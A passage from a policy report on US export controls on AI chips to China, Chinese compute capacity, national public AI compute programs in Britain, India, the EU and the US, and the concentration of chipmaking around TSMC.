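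The 2023 revision also changed how regulators defined a restricted chip and began requiring notification for some chips just below the threshold, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In September 2025, Commerce extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, then suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

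In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, with the United States taking 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, formalized the change in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with a review of each license application.

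The Federal Register text set strict conditions. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold for use in the United States, and it had to show that the exports would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The buyer had to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips, about 2% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company had no current plans for further shipments and did not explain why. It also reports that Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000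 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping firms from using data centers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to a legal analysis by Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies need a license to export or transfer covered chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

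"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H200 chips would reach that threshold. Data centers with linked systems count as one, which makes it harder to split a large rental into small ones. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Formally, the rule controls what happens to the chip rather than the rental, so it depends partly on what the company supplying the chip knows about its customers.

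The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mainly because buyers might divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries already needed licenses for the chips they bought, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May. The new rule matters most for Chinese firms that use a foreign company's chips without owning any.

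Enforcement has been the weak point. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (reported in AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). On December 3, senators from both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm in Singapore. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

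### How much AI compute China can make

SMIC makes Huawei's most advanced chips without EUV machines. It uses older machines that have to expose the same layer several times, and each extra step can ruin the chip. If 50 additional steps each ruined 1% of the chips, only about 60% would survive. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. That June a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Both figures are now old, and Huawei publishes neither its yield nor its output.

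More recent estimates focus on memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it projects that Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Nvidia's lead in total computing power, which is the product of these two ratios, would therefore fall from about 200 to 1 in 2026 to about 100 to 1 in 2028. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

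The gap is smaller among finished data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts to run its computers. Epoch AI based these figures on satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Ascend chips. In November 2026 it put the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger's computing power to grow by about three quarters by early 2028 while its power use doubles, so the projection assumes no improvement in efficiency.

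ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines an H100 equivalent as a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Peak speed leaves out memory, networking and software, which are mostly weaker in Chinese systems, so the measure probably overstates Horinger's real performance. But the 7% figure compares two sites rather than two countries, so it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use in smaller data centers or rent abroad.

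Leaks and licensing decisions may have affected China's compute in 2026 more than anything Huawei built. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had more than seven times Horinger's computing power. The smuggled chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate draw nearly nine times as much power as Horinger, if the two figures measure power in the same way, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt.

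Chinese chips are further along in inference (running a trained model for users) than in training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are starting to power training. In December 2026 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. This is good evidence that Ascend chips work in a commercial service, but the statement doesn't specify how much traffic they handle, and serving a model is easier to spread over many slower chips than training is.

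The claims about training are bolder and less certain. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to use domestic ones at some extra cost when Western chips are hard to get.

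### What the AI chip controls cost American suppliers

The clearest example of a direct loss is in Nvidia's accounts. In April 2025, Washington began requiring licenses to export the company's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so few other customers wanted it. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer sell, and warned that it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

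Losses on ordinary accelerators are harder to estimate. Manufacturing, packaging and memory have all been in short supply, so Nvidia could probably sell another customer a chip that it couldn't sell to China. While the shortage lasts, a control may cost chip suppliers little and leave more chips for other buyers. Suppliers would lose sales once supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese chipmakers grew large enough to compete abroad. The January 2026 rule also assumes that selling chips to China can leave fewer for American buyers, since it requires that exports not delay American orders.

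Cloud companies may face quicker losses from the remote access rule. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since November 19. The figure covers only a few weeks, and some of the delayed business may still receive a license.

### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls hold China back during the years that matter most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips waiting in Hong Kong amounted to a fifth of those three million.

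Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang has said the controls could help Huawei build a protected market, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) estimates the size of the market that Nvidia could lose, but this is an investment commentator's forecast, not a measured effect of the controls.

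Critics of export controls can draw a serious argument from economic models. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, Japan's closed home market turned its memory chip makers into exporters by giving them enough sales to lower their costs through learning. A ban on accelerator exports to China closes the Chinese market in much the same way, although a foreign government imposes it. If the ban doubles a Chinese foundry's cumulative output of accelerators, a learning rate of 22% would cut its unit cost by about a fifth.

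The same literature also supports the controls. Foundries learn much of what they know from abroad, and Goldberg and colleagues stress that this learning is not automatic, because firms can restrict access to frontier technology and cut off particular countries. Restrictions on machines also limit how much a foundry can improve through practice. SMIC can get better at exposing a layer several times, but practice won't give it an EUV machine. The argument about captive markets is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on machines. A government could allow sales of accelerators and block sales of the machines that make them without contradicting itself.

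Beijing's decision to hold back H200 imports weakens the case for selling chips to keep Chinese buyers dependent. China's government seems willing to protect Huawei's market even when Washington allows exports. It already had a 70% self-sufficiency target before 2022, so Chinese investment in chips is not by itself evidence that the controls provoked it. But the controls may have made the government's policy much easier to carry out by making domestic chips more attractive to private companies, which had preferred Nvidia.

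Researchers could test the two arguments by comparing Chinese firms' progress in products that the United States restricted with their progress in unrestricted ones, among chips and machines that received similar subsidies. Faster progress in the restricted products would support the critics. Researchers could also use the H200 licenses for a smaller test, comparing the companies that obtained about 10,000 chips each with similar companies that got none. If the buyers cut their Ascend orders relative to the other companies, foreign chips do displace domestic ones. If their Ascend orders stayed the same because they needed every chip they could find, the sales would only have added to China's compute.

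Chip quality would also help to distinguish the arguments. If the critics are right, Huawei's yields and performance per chip should approach Nvidia's as it gains experience. Epoch AI projects that the gap in memory supply will narrow but the gap in performance will widen, which partly supports each side. Stockpiles complicate any such test in its early years. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, partly because Chinese firms were buying ahead of tighter rules, and those machines can run for many years.

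Both accounts could be right about different periods. The controls may leave China with much less compute until about 2028 and a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a government values a few years' lead in AI, which studies of chip sales can't determine.

### Why chips and AI models can diverge

China's best AI models have trailed the American leaders by much less than Horinger's 7% might suggest. That doesn't contradict the estimates of the chip gap, because the chip gap is a ratio and the gap in models is usually measured in months. A short calculation converts one into the other.

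If the leading companies use four times as much compute for their best model each year, and better methods also triple what they get from each unit, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute that learns the new methods immediately would then be log(10) ÷ log(12) years behind, or about 11 months. Each further tenfold reduction in compute adds only another 11 months, so a lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about 22 months behind. The lag grows if new methods spread slowly, and shrinks if the lab concentrates its chips on one model while the leader divides its own among many projects and customers.

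Chinese models are also a poor measure of Chinese chips because developers trained many of them on foreign chips. DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for the final training run of V3. Nvidia built the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the 2023 revision banned it. V3's success shows either that the 2022 limits were too loose or that DeepSeek used its chips very well, but it reveals little about Huawei's progress.

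A chip shortage can hurt a country's AI companies even when their best models score well, because labs with less compute can try fewer ideas and serve fewer users. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese AI leaders stressed the compute gap in January 2026 despite the strength of their models.

The remote access rule may show how much rented chips have helped Chinese labs keep up. SemiAnalysis expects that these labs may move their training to China and run finished models overseas, so more of their most demanding work would depend on domestic or smuggled chips. If Chinese models fall noticeably further behind in the year after the February 2027 deadline, rented foreign compute was probably an important reason the gap had stayed small.

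## What national AI compute programs buy and how large they are

National AI compute programs use public money or public purchasing to secure more compute at home, whereas export controls limit the compute a rival can get. The programs differ mainly in what the money buys.

| What the state does | Example | Who owns or runs it | Users | Money | Accelerators | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
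| Buys a supercomputer for researchers | Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | University of Bristol | Researchers, businesses, public bodies | £225 million | 5,448 | Running since July 2025 |
| Subsidizes rented chips | IndiaAI Mission | Private data center companies | Start-ups, researchers, government agencies | ₹103.7 billion for the whole mission | About 38,000 on offer | Running, with low use |
| Backs commercial data centers | EU AI gigafactories | Industry-led consortia | Businesses, researchers, public bodies | €30 billion, up to a third of it public | At least 600,000 planned | Bidding under way |
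| Funds domestic AI hardware | US letters of intent, July 2026 | Seven chip companies | Makers of AI chips and servers | Up to $874 million | None | Preliminary agreements |
| Helps private builders | US loan for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant | Private power company | Microsoft's data centers | $1 billion loan | None directly | Plant to be restarted |

Only the British and Indian programs in this table provide compute today.

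### Britain's supercomputer and India's rented chips

The British government paid for Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol built and runs with the computer maker HPE and Nvidia. It contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 accelerators (University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*). In its first year it supported about 1,000 projects with more than 4,000 users, who worked on subjects such as dementia, air pollution and language models for Welsh and Cornish (University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*). Running nonstop and shared equally, the machine would have given each project about five accelerators for the year, which is plenty for most academic research but far too few to train a frontier model.

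In April 2026 a technology minister told Parliament that the British government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The money will pay for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold increase in the AI Research Resource, the network that includes Isambard-AI.

Private companies own most of the chips in India's program. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years, or about $1.2 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. More than 40% of this is for compute, and the rest is for data, training, start-ups and other purposes. Data center companies such as Yotta and Tata Communications bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator, at a fixed hourly price. Start-ups, researchers and public agencies apply for time on them, and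 the state pays part of the bill, 40% to 60% according to a consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026).

PIB, the Indian government's press office, describes more than 38,000 "high-end" GPUs at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 cents. A tender table reproduced on the personal blog veda.ng shows that companies bid that little only for less powerful chips, while bids for Nvidia's H100 ranged from ₹134 to ₹153. The average bid over the first three rounds was about ₹115, so ₹65 may be roughly what a typical user pays after a 40% subsidy. With the same subsidy, an H100 user would pay at least ₹80.

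The language-model company Sarvam is a large recipient of the subsidy. It reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹2.47 billion, of which the state paid ₹987 million, or about 40%. In return, the state may take 1% to 2% of the company. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* links the deal to a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million.

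It is unclear how much of Sarvam's work depended on the subsidy. A company that can raise $300 million could probably have paid $11 million for compute itself. But investors may have offered the $300 million partly because the state had already backed Sarvam, so the funding round doesn't prove that the company would have trained the same models without the subsidy.

The Indian government has also ordered its own computer, capable of about 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, for a government data center in Delhi, according to the news agency ANI (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026).

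### Europe's gigafactories

EuroHPC, the EU body that buys public supercomputers, has deployed 12 and is setting up 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small firms free support in using such machines. The AI gigafactories are meant to be much bigger, and private consortia will build and run them. Public bodies will buy time on them in advance, so that each project has a dependable first customer. EuroHPC hopes this will bring in more than €20 billion of private investment (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)).

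The EU's AI Gigafactories plan allows for up to four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven go ahead, they will have at least 600,000 accelerators. At that minimum, the headline budget of €30 billion is €50,000 per accelerator, including buildings and power equipment. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per accelerator, so the budget is plausible, but it leaves little room for higher chip prices.

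The public money is much less certain. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (community.era.gv.at, 2026) gives the public share as up to €10 billion. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which it expects member states to match. That would make the firm total €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. Most of the rest depends on an EU budget that begins in 2028, which member states have not agreed on.

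According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each project in the first of two groups can get up to €100 million from the EU in an initial phase and up to another €400 million later, with matching national money. These projects seem to be the four medium-sized sites. At €50,000 per accelerator, a site with 75,000 would cost €3.75 billion. Public customers would therefore cover about 5% of the cost in the first phase and 27% if both phases were fully funded. Investors would have to find other customers for most of the capacity.

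EuroHPC first asked for gigafactory bids by November 12, 2026, but extended the first group's deadline to February 4, 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their contributions (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidding for the second group closed on December 3. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories operating within 18 months, so none is likely to open before 2028.

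### Washington's turn to AI hardware

The US government spent most of its CHIPS Act money on fabs, but in 2026 it began directing new grants toward the parts that connect AI chips and supply them with data. In July the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth up to $874 million with seven companies. GlobalFoundries could receive $300 million to develop equipment that uses light to move data between chips, Kepler $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam $140 million for tools that help stack and join chips. The other four would share $189 million.

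Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the change. He argues that the United States will never make all its own chips and should spend public money on bottlenecks, because AI systems now depend as much on memory and data links as on smaller transistors. His reading of the technology is sensible, since a faster accelerator is of little use if data reaches it too slowly.

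The sums are too small to call this a new strategy yet. The letters amount to less than 3% of the $31.7 billion in fab grants, and they are not final awards. They support research and development, so they add no compute in the near term. The program could also succeed technically without making American compute more plentiful, much as LISP machines worked but were overtaken by ordinary computers.

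Cytera also praises the awards for avoiding permanent state ownership. That praise is hard to reconcile with other Commerce deals this year, in which the government took shares in return for funding.

### The chip tax credit and data centers

The largest American subsidy for AI compute may be Section 48D of the tax code, a 35% credit that Congress wrote for new chip factories. It also covers plants that make chipmaking equipment. Michel (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* that letting the credit expire on schedule would be the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout.

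A data center operator can't claim the credit on its servers, so it benefits only if the credit makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. Such indirect benefits can be large. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* makes this point about electricity, where tax credits for power plants lower the bills of the data centers that buy from them.

For chips, though, subsidies probably lower the buyer's price only slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accelerator sells for $30,000 and its maker pays a foundry $3,000 to produce it, half of which covers the fab and its machines. A 35% credit would cut that half by $525, so the buyer would save less than 2% even if the foundry and the chip designer passed on every dollar. The saving would be larger for memory, where manufacturing makes up more of the price. But while accelerators are scarce, their sellers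 have little reason to pass on any of the credit.

A better version of the argument is that if the credit leads chipmakers to build more fabs than they otherwise would, it eventually relieves the shortage, and data center operators benefit most. But a credit that only moves a planned fab from Taiwan to Arizona gives data centers no extra chips.

The industry has treated data centers as outside the Section 48D credit. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to expand it to cover companies that build AI data centers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) also leaves Section 48D out of its list of federal tax breaks to take away from new data centers. It lists incentives for investing in poor areas, favorable treatment of property trusts, and full immediate deduction of equipment costs. The chip equipment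 industry wants Congress to extend the credit (Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*).

Immediate deduction directly benefits data centers, on which companies spend very large sums. A company that spends $1 billion on servers and pays tax at 21% saves $210 million in the first year if it deducts the whole cost at once. If it deducts a fifth each year, it saves the same total over five years, at $42 million a year. At a discount rate of 8% a year, getting the money early is worth about $29 million, or 3% of what the company spent.

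The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), an advocacy report, says that federal policy let three companies avoid $50 billion of tax in 2025. If much of that came from faster deductions, the companies have only postponed some of the tax. The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes, argues that slower deductions would discourage some data center investment without raising much revenue in the long run. The Senate staff reply that the companies need no incentive because they are already building so fast. Neither side measures how much data center construction the deductions cause.

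Governments also help private builders with loans and power. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, cites a $1 billion federally backed loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for Microsoft's data centers. If the borrower repays the loan, the subsidy is much smaller than the loan's face value. For example, federal backing that lowered the interest rate by two percentage points would save the borrower about $20 million a year.

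### Public programs beside private spending

The four largest cloud and AI infrastructure spenders plan to invest about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Other totals differ because they count different companies and purposes. The Senate staff put the largest cloud companies' data center spending at roughly $700 billion, and the Tax Foundation cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion for a few of them.

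| Program or company | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, all purposes | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) | Five years from 2024 | veda.ng |
| UK public compute | Up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) | To 2030 | Parallel Parliament |
| EU gigafactories, public share | Up to €10 billion (about $12 billion) | Mostly from 2028 | community.era.gv.at |
| US letters of intent for AI hardware | Up to $0.9 billion | Not final | Cytera |
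| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2026 | Fortune |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 2026 | Fortune |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026 | Fortune |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026 | Fortune |

The four public programs total about $17 billion over several years, much of it only promised so far, while the four companies will spend that much in a little over eight days.

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because their figures cover the whole world and include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The public programs also have different goals. A university group that needs five accelerators benefits greatly from Isambard-AI, however much Microsoft spends. But a government that wants its firms to train frontier models has to compete with the companies' spending, and none of these public budgets is close to that size.

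Tax relief may be worth more than the more visible programs. If half of the $700 billion qualified for immediate deduction, the 3% gain in the earlier example would be worth about $10 billion to the companies in a single year. The actual figure depends on interest rates and on how much they build in the United States, but it would be many times larger than the letters of intent for AI hardware.

### Who uses the compute, and how much sits idle

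India's use of public compute is better documented than that of most governments. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, IndiaAI told its suppliers in a letter that they had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported a similar proportion in March and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

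Slow allocation can explain why 62% of the GPUs had no user, but not why users left 41% of their assigned GPUs idle. Lack of money is a better explanation for the second problem, since users typically pay about 60% of the bill.

By August 2026 India had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) for 237 projects, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The total can't include Sarvam, whose allocation alone is about 18 million GPU-hours, so the companies building large models must be using considerably more. Still, a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

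By February 2026, nearly two years into the program, IndiaAI had received ₹4 billion, or 3.9% of its five-year budget. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that, according to a parliamentary committee, the program spent only ₹192 million in its first financial year, about 11% of a budget the government had already cut. Officials blamed the time they needed to set up institutions and write guidelines. The program's design also explains part of the underspending, because the state pays only when somebody uses a chip.

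India is now changing that design, which protected taxpayers from idle capacity. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that suppliers may sell unused GPU time to customers abroad at commercial prices. It also reports that in the latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of time in advance and hand it out as users apply.

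If those GPUs cost the earlier average of ₹115 an hour and the government paid for every hour, five years would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the mission's budget. The government would also take on the risk that they go unused. If 22% of the hours were used, each hour used would cost it about ₹520. Buying in advance gives suppliers the certainty to invest, which is also the idea behind the European gigafactories, but it does not by itself create users.

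In Britain, by contrast, the University of Bristol reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has attracted more demand than it could meet. This may reflect price rather than greater need, since UKRI, the public body that funds British research, awards time on the machine free, like a grant, while most Indian users have to pay. The number of applications also doesn't show how much of the machine's time researchers use. For comparison, ARCHER2, a British research supercomputer outside the AI program, ran at 94% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026 (ARCHER2 (2026)).

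The worst reports of idle capacity come from China. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure is old and did not come from an audit. Less than a year later, Chinese AI leaders were complaining about a shortage of compute. Both accounts could be right if investors built data centers in the wrong places or filled them with chips suited to other work.

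India has a milder version of this mismatch. The head of a research unit at the Indian Institute of Science told Singh that many of the available GPUs are better suited to inference than to training frontier models. A consultant estimated that training accounts for about 80% of the GPU-hours used, although more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access want inference. He also said that a seven-day limit on leases makes adapting an existing model risky, because the work may not finish in time.

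Neither country seems to publish waiting times. In Britain, one UKRI scheme gives each small project 10,000 GPU-hours on approval, to be used within three months (UKRI). That is equivalent to about five GPUs running continuously. Another scheme offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours per project over six months, so the largest award was equivalent to about 230 GPUs running continuously. DeepSeek used roughly nine times as many GPUs for the final training run of V3. Britain also reserves some time on Isambard-AI for companies in its £500 million Sovereign AI program.

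Both governments have to choose between many small users and a few large ones. The Indian research head warned that handing out GPUs in order of application would favor institutions that are already good at writing proposals. A partner at the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving users, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Concentrating them makes the choice of company more important. Sarvam released its own models, then announced in November 2026 that it would also run other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call the questions about this move legitimate but put more of the blame on a policy that picks companies without building an industry around them.

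Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that compute gets cheaper every year without public help, while good data on India's languages does not appear by itself, so subsidizing compute mostly makes it available sooner. But some researchers may not have been able to afford compute this year even with falling prices, and demand has kept the most advanced chips scarce. His argument is stronger for established companies than for universities.

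Europe's auditors have so far focused more on planning than on use. In a 2024 report on AI policy before the gigafactories, they criticized vague and outdated investment targets and poor coordination and monitoring (heise's *EU Court of Auditors*). The gigafactory tender sets numbers that auditors can check, but these are for accelerators installed, and India's experience suggests that hours used would be a better measure.

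### How much goes to foreign chipmakers

Most public compute programs buy foreign chips, even when their stated purpose is technological independence. Nvidia supplied 14,376 (77%) of the 18,693 GPUs in India's first bidding round, and the rest included chips from AMD, another American company. The Indian government acknowledges on its Digital India website that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". In Britain, Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips and the smaller Dawn machine uses Intel's.

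The share of the money that leaves the country is harder to calculate. When India subsidizes an hour on an H100, it pays an Indian data center company, which has to cover the cost of power, buildings and staff as well as the chip. India has published its planned spending by purpose, but not its actual spending by purpose or supplier. The share of chips that are foreign is therefore only a rough upper limit on the share of spending that goes abroad.

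Europe is trying to reserve some of the work for its own firms. The gigafactory rules allow consortia to buy from Europe or "likeminded countries", and part of the purchasing may go to European start-ups. But the European Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the consortia can get chips, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (cde.ual.es). At least the first generation of gigafactories will probably give Europe more control over where its compute is and who may use it, but little more over who makes the chips.

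## Concentration in chipmaking and in frontier AI

Governments buy accelerators from several brands, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Chipmaking became this concentrated over decades when several states were funding new competitors. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, though less so.

### How few companies are left

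There is no official count of the companies at the leading edge of chipmaking, and industry tallies differ in whether they include late starters and firms that make chips only for themselves. For logic chips, they usually start with more than 20 companies in the early 2000s.

| Period | Companies making the most advanced logic chips | Companies making DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–92 | Not comparable | 32 in Irwin and Klenow's data, not all at once |
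| Early 2000s | More than 20 (130 nanometers) | Four dominant |
| Mid-2010s | About six (14 and 16 nanometers) | Three |
| About 2020 | Two (below 10 nanometers) | Three |
| 2026 | Three (2 nanometers) | Three |

Bown and Wang put the shares behind the 2020 figure at 92% for TSMC and 8% for Samsung. GlobalFoundries had dropped out in 2018, when it gave up its 7-nanometer process. The count has since risen because Intel returned. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did.

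Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Samsung's share fell from 10% to 6% over the same period, and SMIC had 5%. These shares depend on what counts as a foundry. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecast a 44% share for TSMC in 2026 using a wider definition that includes companies making their own designs. The 75% figure is more useful to a chip designer looking for a manufacturer because it covers the firms that sell that service.

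### Why the number fell

A leading-edge fab costs so much that companies able to keep one full have an advantage. If the owner spreads a $20 billion cost over five years and the fab can process a hypothetical 500,000 wafers a year, the building and machines cost $8,000 per wafer when the fab is full and $16,000 when it is half full. A company also has to pay for the next generation a few years later. In 2021 TSMC announced that it would spend $100 billion on new capacity over three years, more than twice what Congress set aside for CHIPS factory incentives over five years.

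Learning by doing widens the cost gap between large and small producers. Suppose TSMC and Samsung had each made wafers in proportion to their shares of foundry revenue, and neither learned from anyone else. If each doubling of a foundry's total output cut its cost per wafer by 22%, a Samsung wafer would cost 2.4 times as much as a TSMC one. The ratio falls to about 1.6 if a foundry learns a seventh as much from a wafer made elsewhere as from its own, which is the rate Goldberg and colleagues estimate between countries. The real gap is probably smaller, because Samsung also gains experience from making chips for its own products. But Counterpoint Research identifies the share of working chips from Samsung's 2-nanometer process as the key to winning advanced orders.

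Customers reinforce the leader's advantage. A chip designer fits its layout to one foundry's process, so switching foundries means redoing much of the engineering. Its orders also help pay for the foundry's next generation of process technology. The AI boom has left TSMC unable to meet demand, and some orders have moved to other foundries. Even so, Samsung's foundry revenue grew 6% in the third quarter of 2026 while the market grew 13%.

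### What state programs did to competition

Taiwan's program at first made the chip industry less concentrated, because TSMC was an additional manufacturer and let companies without fabs enter. Bown and Wang think these companies, including Nvidia, would probably not exist without contract manufacturers. The program increased competition in chip design, but most of the new designers came to depend on the same manufacturer.

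Korea's support helped Samsung, Hyundai and LG enter a memory market dominated by Japanese firms. Hyundai and LG then combined their chip businesses in 1999, under pressure from the Korean government, to form what is now SK Hynix. In 2004 and 2005 Samsung, Hynix and the German company Infineon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices, and some of their executives went to prison. During the price-fixing investigation, American trade officials were also worried that subsidies were pushing memory prices too low.

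Other measures favored established firms. Sematech's dues burdened small chipmakers most. The duties Micron won on Taiwanese chips in 1997, and later on Korean memory in the United States, Japan and the European Union, protected it from newer rivals.

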